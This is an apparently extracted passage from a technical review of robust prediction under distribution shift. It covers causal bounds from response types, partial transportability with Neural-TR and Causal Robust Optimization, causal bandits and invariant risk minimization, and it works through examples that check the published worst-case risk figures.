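### Hundreds of unseen perturbations

Berarducci and colleagues tested their estimator on RPE1, a line of human retinal cells, by predicting the expression of one highly expressed gene from that of nine others. One training environment had 11,485 control cells, and the other had 1,120 cells in which one of four covariate genes had been suppressed. They then measured the error separately in each of 417 environments with perturbations absent from training.

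Least squares had the lower error in about 75% of these environments. Most of the differences were small, and the robust estimator's larger gains came in a minority of environments. When Berarducci and colleagues cut the training data to 100 cells per environment, least squares had the lower error in only 23%. They attribute the reversal to sampling error, which hurts least squares more in small samples. If so, much of the robust estimator's advantage there came from reducing variance rather than from protecting against shifts.

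They chose their tuning parameter by tenfold cross-validation on the training cells, minimizing the part of the loss that measures instability between the two environments. This gave 1.93 with the full data and 0.28 with the reduced data. In the full-data analysis, an approximate check placed 198 of the 417 test environments inside the set that the guarantee covers and the other 219 outside it.

Yang and colleagues used the same cell line but reached a conclusion that looks quite different. They recorded the largest error across 50 test perturbations, and the table gives the average of this error over 20 random selections of the training perturbations. Their own method, the "even-error penalty", penalizes a predictor if the size of its errors depends on the value it predicts.

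| Perturbed genes in training | Least squares | Anchor regression | DRIG | Even-error penalty | DRIG with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.113 | – | – | 0.741 | – |
| 1 | 1.113 | 1.042 | 0.993 | 0.731 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 1.033 | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.730 | 0.678 |
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.729 | 0.677 |

Least squares is the worst method in every row that compares several methods. But Yang and colleagues, following an earlier design by Shen and colleagues, tested on the 50 perturbations where least squares trained on control cells had its largest errors. They also report each method at the tuning value that minimized its test error, which nobody could do in practice. Berarducci and colleagues counted wins over all the remaining perturbations and tuned on training data alone. Both results can be right, because a robust method may do slightly worse in most environments and still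 avoid the largest errors.

DRIG improves slightly on least squares with one perturbed gene and more with three, as one would expect if each perturbation reveals new directions. However, the test perturbations suppressed genes outside the ten in the model. Such a gene may affect the outcome directly, which the shift model of Kostin and colleagues excludes.

### A light tunnel with known causes

Nobody knows the true causal coefficients for the cells, so gene data can't show whether a method recovers them. Berarducci and colleagues therefore also used a light tunnel, a laboratory device whose designers know which variables affect which. It contains a colored light source, small lamps, polarizers and sensors. The outcome was one sensor's infrared reading, which has five direct causes among 17 covariates.

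The data came from 53 environments with 1,000 measurements each. Berarducci and colleagues fitted a model to each of the 1,378 pairs of environments. They gave every covariate three coefficients to allow curved relationships, then tested whether all three were zero. In 521 pairs, cross-validation set the robustness penalty to zero, which made the estimator identical to least squares.

In the other 857 pairs, the robust estimator detected 3.19 of the five causes on average, compared with 3.23 for least squares. It wrongly flagged about 3.8 of the 12 other covariates, compared with 4.3 for least squares. Berarducci and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻¹² for the improvement in rejecting noncauses, but the evidence is weaker than this implies because their test treats the pairs as independent, although each environment appears in up to 52 of them. None of the covariates is an effect of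 the infrared reading, which removes one of the main sources of error for least squares. The experiment measured how well the methods find causes and did not compare their prediction errors after a shift.

### From small linear problems to larger ones

The K562 experiment supports one general claim well, that the ranking of robust methods can reverse when the test data include new kinds of shift. A few small examples are enough to show that this can happen, and they give a good reason to test robust methods on perturbations absent from training, as Kostin and colleagues recommend.

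I don't think the experiments support the claim that the worst-case robust estimator would work on large problems. One perturbation can reveal a third of the directions when there are three covariates, but it might reveal only one in 621 when there are 621. An estimator that ignored the other 620 would predict almost the same value for every cell. The gene experiments are also not independent evidence, because all three papers use cells from data that Joseph Replogle and colleagues published in 2022.

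There is less evidence for nonlinear predictors. Kostin and colleagues expect their results to extend to linear shifts in a learned representation of the covariates, but leave this to future work. Yang and colleagues trained a small neural network with their even-error penalty on simulated data with a curved causal function. Across three shifts, the best setting cut the largest average error from 5.01 to 2.30, while the causal function had an error of about 1. The same setting raised the error from 0.50 to 1.46 when there was no shift.

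### Keeping every candidate that passes a test

A single estimate hides how many other causal functions fit the data. Yang and colleagues describe a way to keep all the candidates that a test does not reject, using training data from one environment. They assume that the outcome is

Y = g₀(X) + ε

where g₀ is the causal prediction function and the noise ε is independent of g₀(X). The errors of g₀ are then equally large, on average, at every predicted value.

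To test a candidate function g, sort the n cases by their predictions. For the k cases with the lowest predictions, add up the squared errors, each minus the overall average squared error, and call the total Dₖ. If the size of the errors doesn't depend on the prediction, these totals stay close to zero. The test statistic is

T(g) = Σₖ Dₖ² / (n²v)

where v is the sample variance of the squared errors. For the true function g₀, this statistic exceeds 0.461 in about 5% of large samples. The set of all candidates with T(g) at most 0.461 therefore contains g₀ in about 95% of them, provided that the squared noise has a finite, nonzero variance.

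The set can remain large however much data one collects. Suppose all the variables at the first hospital are normal. A linear predictor with slopes (b₁, b₂) then has equally large errors at every prediction exactly when

b₁(2 − b₁) + b₂(1 − b₂) = 0

These slopes form a circle through (2, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 1). Yang and colleagues therefore warn that the size of the set may not reflect how well the data identify g₀.

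The true coefficients, (1, 2), are not on the circle. Hidden confounding makes the noise correlated with the causal prediction, which the model rules out. At a predicted value of t, the average squared error of the causal predictor is 2.8 + t²/25, so with enough patients the test would reject the true coefficients. The method tolerates hidden confounding only if the noise is independent of g₀(X). Checking every candidate is also impractical for flexible classes of functions, and Yang and colleagues call the set "conceptual rather than computational".

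They compare their construction to Theodore Anderson and Herman Rubin's 1949 instrumental-variables method, which remains valid when the instruments are weak. The older method suits the two hospitals better because it allows hidden confounding. Under the shift model, the average of Y − βᵀX is the same at every hospital if β is the true coefficient vector, so one can keep every β for which these averages do not differ significantly.

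For the first two hospitals, this gives a narrow strip around β₁ = 1 with no limit on β₂. If a third hospital raises the second dose by 0.1, 100 patients per hospital would usually still leave β₂ unlimited, while 10,000 per hospital would typically confine it to within about 0.5 of its true value. The analyst never has to decide whether the second direction counts as seen, and can then apply the pharmacologists' limit on *a* to whatever range the test leaves.

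## Bounds from causal diagrams for discrete variables

The formula for the worst-case robust risk relies on linear equations, which make little sense for variables such as whether a patient has diabetes or which ward admitted the patient. If every observed variable has finitely many possible values, we can bound a predictor's risk without linear equations, using a causal diagram that the analyst supplies. The diagram has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and a double-headed arrow between any two variables that share a hidden cause.

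### Response types

Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, which first appeared in 1994, explain the central idea with an example. Bob attends 90% of the parties that Ann attends and 10% of those she misses. Any number of hidden causes, such as illness, deadlines or quarrels with Ann, may affect his decision, but together they can produce only four patterns on a given evening: Bob stays home whatever Ann does, attends whatever she does, does the same as she does, or does the opposite. Each pattern is a response type, and a single hidden variable with four values can replace all the hidden causes without changing how Bob behaves.

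Suppose that neither of them came last night, and we want the probability that Bob would have come if Ann had. Let s, o and a be the probabilities that Bob does the same as Ann, does the opposite, and always attends. The attendance records give

s + a = 0.9

o + a = 0.1

Bob's absence on a night when Ann was also absent rules out "always" and "opposite", so the answer is *s*/0.9. The equations allow any *a* from 0 to 0.1, which puts *s* between 0.8 and 0.9 and the answer between 89% and 100%. We can also add assumptions as equations. For example, if we assume Bob never acts out of spite, *o* is 0 and the range narrows to a single value, 89%. The earlier bounds on the share of patients a treatment cures come from the same kind of counting.

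When a hidden cause affects two variables, their response types may be correlated, so we need a joint distribution over them. Balke and Pearl's main application is a trial in which some patients don't take the treatment they were assigned. Each patient has one of four types for how assignment affects taking the treatment and one of four for how the treatment affects recovery, which makes 16 combinations. Every frequency in the trial data is a sum of the probabilities of some of these combinations. The average treatment effect is the share of patients the treatment helps minus the share it harms, so it is also a linear function of these probabilities. Its smallest and largest values consistent with the observed frequencies are sharp bounds, which standard software can find exactly by linear programming.

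These bounds can be much tighter than those from comparing averages. Suppose that clinics A and B each treat half of their patients, and that chance decides which clinic a patient attends. At clinic A all the treated patients recover, at clinic B none of them do, and at neither clinic does anyone recover without treatment. The earlier method of intersecting the clinics' intervals for each mean gives an average effect between 0 and 0.5. The response types give more:

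- Anyone whom clinic A would treat recovers with treatment, and anyone whom clinic B would treat does not. No patient is therefore someone both clinics would treat.
- Since each clinic treats half, every patient is someone exactly one clinic would treat.
- Patients whom only clinic A would treat go untreated at clinic B and don't recover there, so the treatment helps them.
- Patients whom only clinic B would treat go untreated at clinic A and don't recover there either, so they never recover.

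The treatment therefore helps exactly half of the patients and harms none, so the average effect is 0.5. This reasoning requires the two clinics' patients to have the same mix of types, not just the same average outcomes. It doesn't always narrow the range. With the earlier clinics' numbers and a yes-or-no outcome, the range is still 0.04 to 0.44.

Balke and Pearl's reduction worked for particular diagrams. Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data*, extended it to every causal diagram whose observed variables have finitely many values. They prove that "canonical" models, in which hidden causes also have finitely many values, can reproduce everything such a diagram allows, including the results of experiments and what would have happened to the same person under another treatment. The number of values a hidden cause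 needs is the product of the numbers of response types of all the variables that hidden causes link together. For example, if a binary covariate affects a binary outcome and the two share a hidden cause, the covariate has 2 response types and the outcome has 4, so the hidden cause needs 2 × 4 = 8 values.

### Marking what may change

A selection diagram extends a causal diagram to show what may differ between environments. For each source environment, it has an extra node with arrows to the variables whose mechanisms may differ between that source and the target environment, where people will use the predictor. A variable's mechanism includes both how the variable responds to its direct causes and how its hidden causes are distributed. Leaving out an arrow assumes that the variable's mechanism is the same in both environments.

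Causal researchers call the target risk transportable when these assumptions and the source data determine it exactly. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) studies the remaining cases. It defines partial transportability as finding an upper bound on a target quantity that holds in every set of models consistent with the selection diagram and the source distributions. If the quantity is a classifier's error rate, the smallest such bound is the classifier's worst-case risk.

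Unlike the robustness sets of Kostin and colleagues, a selection diagram does not limit how strongly a marked mechanism can change, so the worst case includes extreme changes.

Jalaldoust and colleagues compute the limit using a separate canonical model for each environment. The model for each source must reproduce that source's data. If no selection arrow points to a variable, its response types must have the same distribution in the source and the target. They prove that maximizing the risk under these constraints gives a sharp upper bound.

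### One drug and two hospitals without linear equations

The smallest example is abstract, with one binary covariate X, one binary outcome Y and a hidden confounder. To make it concrete, we can let X record whether a patient gets a drug and Y whether the patient relapses. A northern and a southern hospital have records, and a new hospital has none. Patients at the new hospital respond to the drug like those at the northern hospital, and its doctors prescribe like those at the southern hospital.

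The classifier predicts a relapse exactly when the patient doesn't get the drug. Jalaldoust and colleagues report an error of about 11% in the north and 6% in the south, but their equations imply 9.5% and 5.5%. Whether the classifier is wrong about a patient at the new hospital depends on the patient's response type and treatment.

| Response type | Without the drug | With the drug | When the classifier is wrong |
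|---|---|---|---|
| Never relapses | No relapse | No relapse | If untreated |
| Always relapses | Relapse | Relapse | If treated |
| Harmed by the drug | No relapse | Relapse | Always |
| Helped by the drug | Relapse | No relapse | Never |

The northern records constrain the response types as follows.

| Northern patients | Share | Possible types |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated, no relapse | 4.75% | Never relapses, or harmed |
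| Untreated, relapse | 18.25% | Always relapses, or helped |
| Treated, no relapse | 72.25% | Never relapses, or helped |
| Treated, relapse | 4.75% | Always relapses, or harmed |

At the new hospital, each type must make up the same share of patients as in the north, and 14% of patients must get the drug, as in the south. The southern relapse rates add no constraint because patients there respond to the drug differently.

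Let n, r and m be the shares of the new hospital's patients who never relapse, who always relapse, and whom the drug harms. A subscript 0 means untreated and 1 means treated. The program then maximizes

n₀ + r₁ + m₀ + m₁

The objective and all the constraints are linear, and the example is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the drug has no effect, so the 77% of northern patients who didn't relapse would have stayed well with or without it, and the other 23% would have relapsed either way. The northern classifier then works only because doctors there mostly treat patients who were going to stay well. If doctors at the new hospital treat 14% of patients, all of whom would relapse either way, the classifier is wrong about every treated patient. It is also wrong about the 77% who stay well untreated, so its risk is 91%.

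The risk rises to 95.75% in a slightly different model, where the drug harms the 4.75% of northern patients who were treated and relapsed, because the classifier is then wrong about that type wherever it occurs. No model can give a higher risk. The 18.25% of northern patients who relapsed untreated belong to types that the classifier gets right when they are untreated. The new hospital treats only 14% of patients, so at least 4.25% of its patients are untreated and belong to these types, and the classifier is right about them.

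At the other extreme, the drug could help most patients and the classifier could be almost perfect. The classifier's target risk could therefore be anywhere from about 0 to 95.75%, and collecting more records from the two hospitals would not narrow this range. If relapses at the new hospital followed the northern hospital's equations and prescriptions followed the southern hospital's, the risk would be 9.5%, but those equations cannot be determined from the records.

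Jalaldoust and colleagues report a worst-case risk of 0.18 for this classifier. They found this value with a neural search instead of solving the program directly, and it is far below the true maximum.

### A classifier that uses only an effect

Another of their examples compares three classifiers. A hidden factor H equals 1 in 20% of cases. The outcome Y has eleven causes, H and ten observed binary variables, and equals 1 when an odd number of them equal 1. A covariate W is usually a copy of H. Another covariate, Z, is an effect of Y that copies Y 90% of the time and W otherwise. The mechanisms behind the ten observed causes and W may change in the target environment, while those behind Y and Z stay the same.

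| Classifier uses | Reported error in the two sources | Reported error in one possible target |
|---|---|---|
| The ten causes and W | 1% and 4% | 49% |
| The ten causes only | 20% and 20% | 20% |
| Z only | 3% and 5% | 4% |

The classifier that uses W is best in the first source and among the best in the second, because W nearly always indicates the value of H. But in a target where W is the opposite of H, this classifier would be wrong every time. Its reported worst-case risk is about 90%. The classifier that uses only the ten causes is wrong exactly when H equals 1, so its risk is 20% in every possible target.

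The third classifier predicts that Y equals Z. It uses none of the causes of Y, yet its reported worst-case risk is about 5%. We can calculate its risk directly. Z differs from Y only when it copies W and W differs from Y, so

risk = 0.1 × P(W ≠ Y)

This can't exceed 10%, however much W and the ten causes change. Using an effect of the outcome is safe here because the diagram contains the assumption that the mechanism behind Z stays the same. Jalaldoust and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulation of Alzheimer's disease where the mechanism behind blood pressure differed between hospitals. In the worst case, classifiers that used blood pressure did no better than chance, while one that used only a symptom of the disease did better.

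### From lists to neural networks

Listing response types is practical only for a few binary variables. In the three-classifier example, the ten binary causes have 1,024 combinations of values, so the outcome has 2¹⁰²⁴ response types.

The programs can also become polynomial instead of linear when several independent hidden causes act on the same variables, because the observed frequencies are then sums of products of unknown probabilities. Zhang and colleagues note that solving such programs can take exponential time, so they draw random models from a Bayesian posterior distribution and report the range of the answers.

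The method was tested on data from a large trial of aspirin and heparin after a stroke, filtered to imitate hidden confounding. The instrument had ten values, the treatment six and the health outcome four, which makes about 250 billion combinations of response types. Using data from 1,000 patients, the method bounded the mean outcome under aspirin alone between 0.44 and 2.32, on a scale from 0 to 3. Manski's older bounds ran from 0.31 to 2.87, and the true mean was 1.34.

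Jalaldoust and colleagues replace the lists with neural causal models, one for each source and one for the target. In each model, a small network computes each variable from its direct causes and random noise. Two variables with a hidden confounder receive some of the same noise. When the selection diagram has no arrow to a variable, that variable's networks in the source and target share parameters.

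Training adjusts all the networks together to maximize

risk in the target model + Λ × fit to the source data

where Λ is a large number that keeps the source models close to the data. With unlimited data, sufficiently flexible networks and a perfect search, the result is the sharp upper bound.

The Neural-TR algorithm reduces the computation by splitting the diagram into groups of variables linked by hidden causes. If none of a group's mechanisms differ between some source and the target, the algorithm learns the whole group from that source and keeps it fixed. It searches only over the remaining groups and drops variables that don't affect the quantity of interest.

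### Retraining against the worst environment

Neural-TR evaluates a given classifier. To find a better one, Jalaldoust and colleagues use it inside a loop that they call Causal Robust Optimization (CRO):

1. Start with any classifier.
2. Use Neural-TR to find a target environment, consistent with the source data and the diagram, where the classifier has its highest risk.
3. Generate data from that environment and add them to a collection.
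4. Train a new classifier to minimize its largest risk over all the environments in the collection.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the worst new environment is no worse than those already collected, up to a small tolerance.

For discrete variables, the loop provably ends after finitely many rounds. The final classifier's worst-case risk is then within the tolerance of the best possible, if the source data sets are large enough and Neural-TR finds the worst environment each time.

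They demonstrated the loop on Coloured MNIST, a set of images of red or green handwritten digits. The task is to tell whether a digit is at least five. Red goes with a label of 1 in 90% of cases in one source and 80% in the other, and the target may use any relationship between color and label. In the first round, Neural-TR generated an environment where digits labeled 1 were almost always green. The next classifier relied on color, so Neural-TR then generated an environment with the relationship reversed, where the classifier's error was close to 1. After training on both environments, the classifier ignored color and used the digit's shape.

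| Method | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimization, which minimizes the average source error | 0.95 |
| Group distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the largest source error | 0.90 |
| Invariant risk minimization, which seeks features whose best classifier is the same in every source | 0.65 |
| Causal Robust Optimization | 0.25 |

All three standard methods do worse than guessing, which has a risk of 0.5. Red is associated with a label of 1 in both sources, so a method that protects only against mixtures of the sources still benefits from using color. A classifier trained on the images without color also has a risk of 0.25. It could hardly do better, because the usual version of this data set has random errors in a quarter of its labels.

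We can check risks like these without searching over environments. Let e(y, c) be a classifier's error rate on images with label y and color c. The diagram fixes these rates and lets the target assign colors in any way that depends on the label, so

worst-case risk = Σ_y P(y) max_c e(y, c)

For each label, the worst environment uses the color on which the classifier makes more errors. Finding this environment only requires comparing four error rates, though neural networks are still useful for generating the images.

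Jalaldoust and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't direct, because only their method was given the selection diagram. The diagram shows that color can change but the digit's shape can't, which is most of what a classifier needs to know here. The worst-case risks are also higher than the errors in earlier benchmarks, where researchers tested these methods on one held-out environment instead of the worst one. The experiment shows that the loop can use a correct diagram, but not that it learns better than the other methods from the same information.

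### Searches that miss the worst case

Balke and Pearl warned in 1994 that an optimizer can stop at a local maximum or minimum and so produce false bounds. For worst-case risk, this error always makes the risk look lower than it is. If an environment found by the search truly fits the source data, the worst-case risk is at least as high as the risk in that environment, but the search may have missed a worse one.

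The published examples are simple enough to compare the neural search with exact answers.

| Classifier | Reported worst-case risk | Exact worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|
| Relapse predicted from the drug | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| The ten causes and W | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Z only | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The largest gap is in the drug example. Without a hidden confounder, northern relapse rates among treated and untreated patients would carry over to the new hospital. Combining them with the southern prescription rate gives a risk of 0.186, close to the reported 0.18. The search may therefore have found only models in which the confounder has little effect. However, Jalaldoust and colleagues report that a separate random-sampling method gave matching bounds, so the cause could also be an error in how they coded the constraints for both methods.

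The gap changes which classifier one would choose. CRO returned the rule that predicts relapse from the drug, and they describe this rule as the best possible in the worst case. Under the constraints they state, it ties with always predicting a relapse, and the other two fixed rules have a worst-case risk of 100%. Predicting by coin toss has a risk of 50% in every environment, so a hospital that wants a guarantee would do better not to use this classifier.

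Sampling has a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues drew at least 4,000 models in each experiment, enough to ensure with 95% confidence that at most about 2.5% of the posterior probability lies beyond each end of the range. But if the prior gives the worst models very little probability, the sampler will seldom draw them, however many patients are in the data.

A bound is more trustworthy when it comes with a proof that nothing worse is possible, like the argument above that the classifier must be right about at least 4.25% of the new hospital's patients. Exact solvers for linear programs produce such a proof automatically, but gradient training of a neural network does not. Its result is better described as the worst environment found so far.

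### When the diagram is wrong

Even an exact solver's bounds depend on the diagram. If an analyst leaves out the hidden confounder in the drug example, the range from about 0 to 95.75% shrinks to the single value 18.6%. In the three-classifier example, if the mechanism behind Z can change, Z could become the opposite of Y, and the safest classifier would then be wrong every time.

Adding an unnecessary arrow is a smaller mistake, because it admits more models and can only widen the bounds. But an analyst who adds every possible arrow learns nothing. If every mechanism may change without limit, any classifier that doesn't randomize has a worst-case risk of 100%.

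The source data can contradict some diagrams. Suppose a diagram assumes that there is no hidden confounder and that the drug works identically at the northern and southern hospitals. Untreated patients would then relapse equally often at both, but 79% relapse in the north and over 99% in the south. The source data can't test the assumptions that matter most, such as the assumption that the new hospital's doctors will prescribe as the southern doctors do.

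Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that their method applies to a fairly narrow class of problems because it needs a causal diagram. People can seldom draw one for the pixels of an image or the words of a text. Colored MNIST is an exception because its designers added the color themselves and knew how it depended on the label. Jalaldoust and colleagues suggest developing methods for partly known diagrams next.

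### Bounds that guide experiments

The bounds so far concern a predictor that someone must choose before seeing any target data. Park and Lee (2025), in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, use similar bounds to decide which actions to try in the target environment. In a bandit problem, a decision maker repeatedly chooses an action and observes its reward. In a causal bandit, each action sets some variables of a causal diagram to chosen values. Regret is the total reward lost by not always choosing the best action.

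A simplified version of their opening example shows how a policy chosen from old data can fail in a new place. Suppose patients without some hidden factor do well only if they take a drug, and patients with the factor do well only if they don't. If 40% of patients in Houston have the factor, treating everyone succeeds 60% of the time and treating no one succeeds 40% of the time. If 70% have it in Boston, the success rates are 30% and 70%, so treating everyone is the better policy in Houston but the worse one in Boston.

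Park and Lee's algorithm starts with a selection diagram and data from other environments. For each action, it calculates the expected reward exactly if the diagram allows, and otherwise computes bounds. It discards any action whose upper bound is below another action's lower bound. Then it starts experimenting, using a standard rule that chooses the action with the highest optimistic estimate:

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / N)

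Here t is the current round number and N is the number of times the decision maker has tried the action. The second term encourages trying actions about which little is known. If the estimate lies outside the bounds from the old data, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest bound.

One of their simulations had two binary variables, A and B, and data from a source experiment that had set B. Only the mechanism behind A could differ in the target. When the experimenters set B to 0, 83.25% of cases had A = 1, and all of these had a reward of 1. Those cases would turn out the same way if A were set to 1, so setting A = 1 and B = 0 in the target must give a reward of 1 at least 83.25% of the time. Both actions with B = 1 had upper bounds just below 80%, so the algorithm never needed to try them.

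Over 50,000 rounds, its average regret was 48, compared with 130 for a version that used the causal diagram but no source data. In two other simulations, regret fell to 38.6% and 55.1% of what it was without source data. In the first of these, the bounds didn't eliminate any action, so the whole gain came from more accurate optimistic estimates.

All three simulations used the correct selection diagram. If the diagram were wrong, the algorithm could discard the best action before the first round. It would then never try that action, so new data couldn't correct the error as they usually correct a bad initial estimate in a bandit problem. A cautious user could still try the discarded actions occasionally and treat a reward rate outside the bounds as evidence against the diagram. This would add some regret.

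## Data that narrow the set

More patients from the first two hospitals would not reveal the second drug's effect *a*, because neither hospital changed how it doses that drug. Adding another hospital that raised only the first drug's dose would not reveal it either.

### New directions

Suppose instead that a third hospital raises every patient's second dose by 1 unit. Blood pressure there falls by 2 more on average than at the first hospital, so *a* is 2. Raising both doses by 1 unit would identify *a* equally well, because the average fall would be 3 larger and the first drug accounts for 1 of that.

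An environment that changes only the averages adds at most one direction to the seen directions, but one that randomizes both doses independently can add both at once.

A larger shift also reduces the number of patients needed. With a shift of 1 unit, data from 100 patients per hospital give as precise an estimate of *a* as data from 10,000 did with the earlier shift of 0.1 units.

### How many environments invariance methods need

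The same counting problem arises in machine learning when researchers look for features whose best classifier is the same in every environment. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced this approach with a guarantee that requires the number of environments to grow in proportion to the number of parameters in the map that extracts the features. The paper called this guarantee pessimistic because two environments were often enough in its experiments.

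In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) found an exact threshold for the number of environments needed in a simple linear model. Each case has a label of +1 or −1, some invariant features, and *d* environmental features whose averages for each label differ between environments. With unlimited data from each environment, invariant risk minimization finds the best invariant classifier if there are more than *d* environments. With *d* or fewer, it relies on environmental features, and some classifier that uses only those features has a lower training risk than the best invariant one.

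Suppose, for example, that two environmental features each have variance 1. For the label +1, they average (2, 1) in one training environment and (1, 2) in the other, and for the label −1 these averages change sign. The sum of the two features averages 3 for the label +1 in both environments, so the best classifier based on the sum is the same in both. That classifier would usually be wrong in a new environment where the averages for the label +1 are (−1, −1). A third training environment with averages of (2, 0) would reveal the problem, because the sum averages 2 there.

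Later methods need fewer environments because they use more of the data or assume more about it. Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*, prove that comparing averages takes *d* + 1 environments in this model, where *d* is the number of environmental features, but comparing covariances takes only two. Two are enough because the model gives all the environmental features in an environment the same variance, so a change in that variance affects all of them. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) assumes that the covariances of the environmental features are random matrices, and needs a number of environments that grows only with the logarithm of *d*.

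The number of environments is therefore a poor measure of how informative a data set is. If a second environment changed the variance of only half the environmental features, comparing covariances would not identify the other half.

For nonlinear features, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that there is a predictor that nearly matches the invariant one on the training data and is nearly optimal for the method's objective. Once the averages move far enough from those seen in training, this predictor behaves like an ordinary classifier on almost every case. The method can avoid this only if the training environments roughly cover the possible test environments.

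### Covariates and outcomes from the test hospital

A new hospital may share its dosing records before it has any outcomes. As before, these records reveal the shift but not *a*.

Kostin and colleagues suggest using the test hospital's matrix E[XXᵀ] as the limit M on the shift. This is safe but too cautious, because it counts the ordinary variation between patients as part of the shift. Suppose *a* lies between −3 and 3 and the doses shift with mean squares of 1 and 1.5. This choice of M then raises the guaranteed risk of least squares from 26 to 43. Subtracting the first hospital's matrix Σ from E[XXᵀ] removes the ordinary variation.

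A few outcomes narrow the set far more. If the new hospital has raised every second dose by 1 unit, the average doses and average fall in blood pressure of 100 of its patients estimate *a* with a standard error of about 0.17. The hospital would not have to share individual records.

### Choosing the next experiment

Kostin and colleagues propose that researchers who can choose what to vary next find the causal model that is least favorable to the current predictor, then choose the intervention that most reduces the worst-case robust risk. They leave the method to future work, but we can work out how much an experiment would help in the drug example.

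A perfect experiment on the second drug lets the hospital switch to the best predictor for the true *a*. It therefore lowers the robust risk by exactly the regret of the current predictor. For the minimax-regret predictor with γ = γ′ = 1, that is at most 4.5. More generally, suppose that a drug's effect lies between −L and L, its dose has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the others, and the dose may shift with strength γ′. The largest possible saving is

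γ′²L² / (1 + γ′)

Suppose a third drug's effect lies between −5 and 5, but its dose will shift with a mean square of only 0.1. An experiment on this drug would save at most 0.23. Its effect is more uncertain than the second drug's, but the uncertainty does much less harm.

*Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (Maringgele and Etesami, 2026) chooses among experiments on discrete variables by how narrow each is guaranteed to make the bounds, whatever its result. In one example, 20% of people are treated and recover, 10% are treated and don't, 30% recover untreated, and 40% are untreated and don't recover. These figures put the share who would recover only with treatment between 0 and 0.6. A trial that measures the recovery rate with treatment guarantees a width of at most 0.5, and so does a trial that measures it without treatment. Running both guarantees a width of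 at most 0.4. The actual width can be smaller than the guarantee. For example, it falls to 0.2 if the trial with treatment finds that only 20% recover.

This criterion is cautious because it gives an experiment no value if any possible result, however unlikely, would leave the bounds unchanged. The guarantee for the drugs is similarly pessimistic. At γ = γ′ = 1, an experiment on the second drug lowers the best guaranteed risk only from 11.5 to 9.5, because *a* might turn out to be −3. Since *a* is actually 2, the risk would fall from 6.5 to 2.

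Maringgele and Etesami prove that finding the best set of experiments within a budget is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. A diagram with seven binary variables can have 16,384 candidate experiments. When the aim was to pick a single experiment, two checks that use only the causal diagram and the quantity of interest ruled out 50–88% of the candidates on average.

Researchers can also choose experiments one after another. Ailer and colleagues suggest choosing a few instruments for each round, weighing the new directions that each would reveal against its cost, and then combining the results. If one experiment shows that β₁ = 1 and another that β₁ + β₂ = 3, the coefficients are (1, 2). The combined estimate converges to the estimate from an experiment that applied every instrument at once. This is useful in biology, where giving cells or animals many drugs together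 might kill them.

### Proxies for a hidden confounder

All these experiments change the covariates. They don't help when the hidden confounder shifts, for example because the new hospital's patients are sicker. The shift model excludes such shifts, but a proxy, meaning a recorded variable that carries information about the confounder, can help with them.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) uses hidden confounding to explain why models that use all available covariates often transfer better than models that use only the outcome's causes. In one of the paper's simulations, the outcome rises with the covariate within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data slopes downward because the confounder's average differs between environments. Adding a proxy for the confounder improved predictions in new environments.

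Earlier methods that use proxies for a confounder assumed completeness. For discrete variables, this requires, among other things, that the matrix of proxy probabilities given the confounder be invertible, so no two confounder values can give the proxy the same distribution. Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026) drop this invertibility requirement in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*. They assume that only the confounder's distribution changes between environments, while its effects on the covariates, the proxy and the outcome stay the same.

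Two confounder values belong to the same latent equivalence class if they give the proxy exactly the same distribution. Suppose patients have a mild illness, a severe infection or heart failure, and the records contain only a triage nurse's warning flag. The nurse flags 20% of the patients with the mild illness and 80% of those with each severe condition. The two severe conditions then form one class and the mild illness forms the other.

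The table describes patients with identical covariates at two source hospitals and a target hospital. Nobody observes the two middle columns.

| Hospital | Share flagged | Share mild | Share severe | Average stay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First source | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Second source | 0.56 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 8 |
| Target | 0.44 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Unknown |

The mixture matrix has a row for each source and a column for each class, so its rows here are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6). The main condition is that its rank equals the number of classes, and here both are 2. This condition requires at least as many sources as classes, and the sources must mix the classes in sufficiently different ways.

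The target's flag rate is halfway between those of the two sources, so its mix of classes must be halfway between theirs. If each class has the same average stay everywhere, the target's average stay is 6 days, halfway between the sources' averages of 4 and 8 days. We can make this prediction without knowing who is severely ill or how often the nurse flags each class.

If both sources had the same mix, the matrix would have rank 1. Both hospitals would flag 32% of these patients and keep them for 4 days on average, so we could not tell how the stay changes with the flag rate.

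The general proof uses bridge functions. A bridge function depends on the covariates and the proxy, and its average over the proxy equals the average outcome at each source. Many functions may meet this condition, but they all give the same prediction for the target. The difference between any two of them averages to zero at every source, and therefore also at the target, because the target's distribution of the proxy is a weighted combination of the sources' distributions.

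### When a unique prediction is wrong

The prediction could be wrong even though the proof shows that it is unique. In the example, class averages of 2 days for mild patients and 12 for severe patients fit both sources. Suppose infections take 8 days and heart failure takes 16, and each accounts for half of the severe patients at both sources. If all the severe patients at the target have heart failure, the true average at the target is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 16 = 7.6 days. If they all have infections, it is 4.4 days. The flag rate is 44% in both cases, so the method predicts 6 days either way.

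Rahiminasab and colleagues say that differences relevant to the outcome must lie between classes rather than within them, which would rule out this example. But their formal condition requires only that some set of class averages fit the outcomes at the sources, and with two sources and an invertible two-by-two mixture matrix, some pair of averages always does. The prediction is correct only if the same averages also hold at the target.

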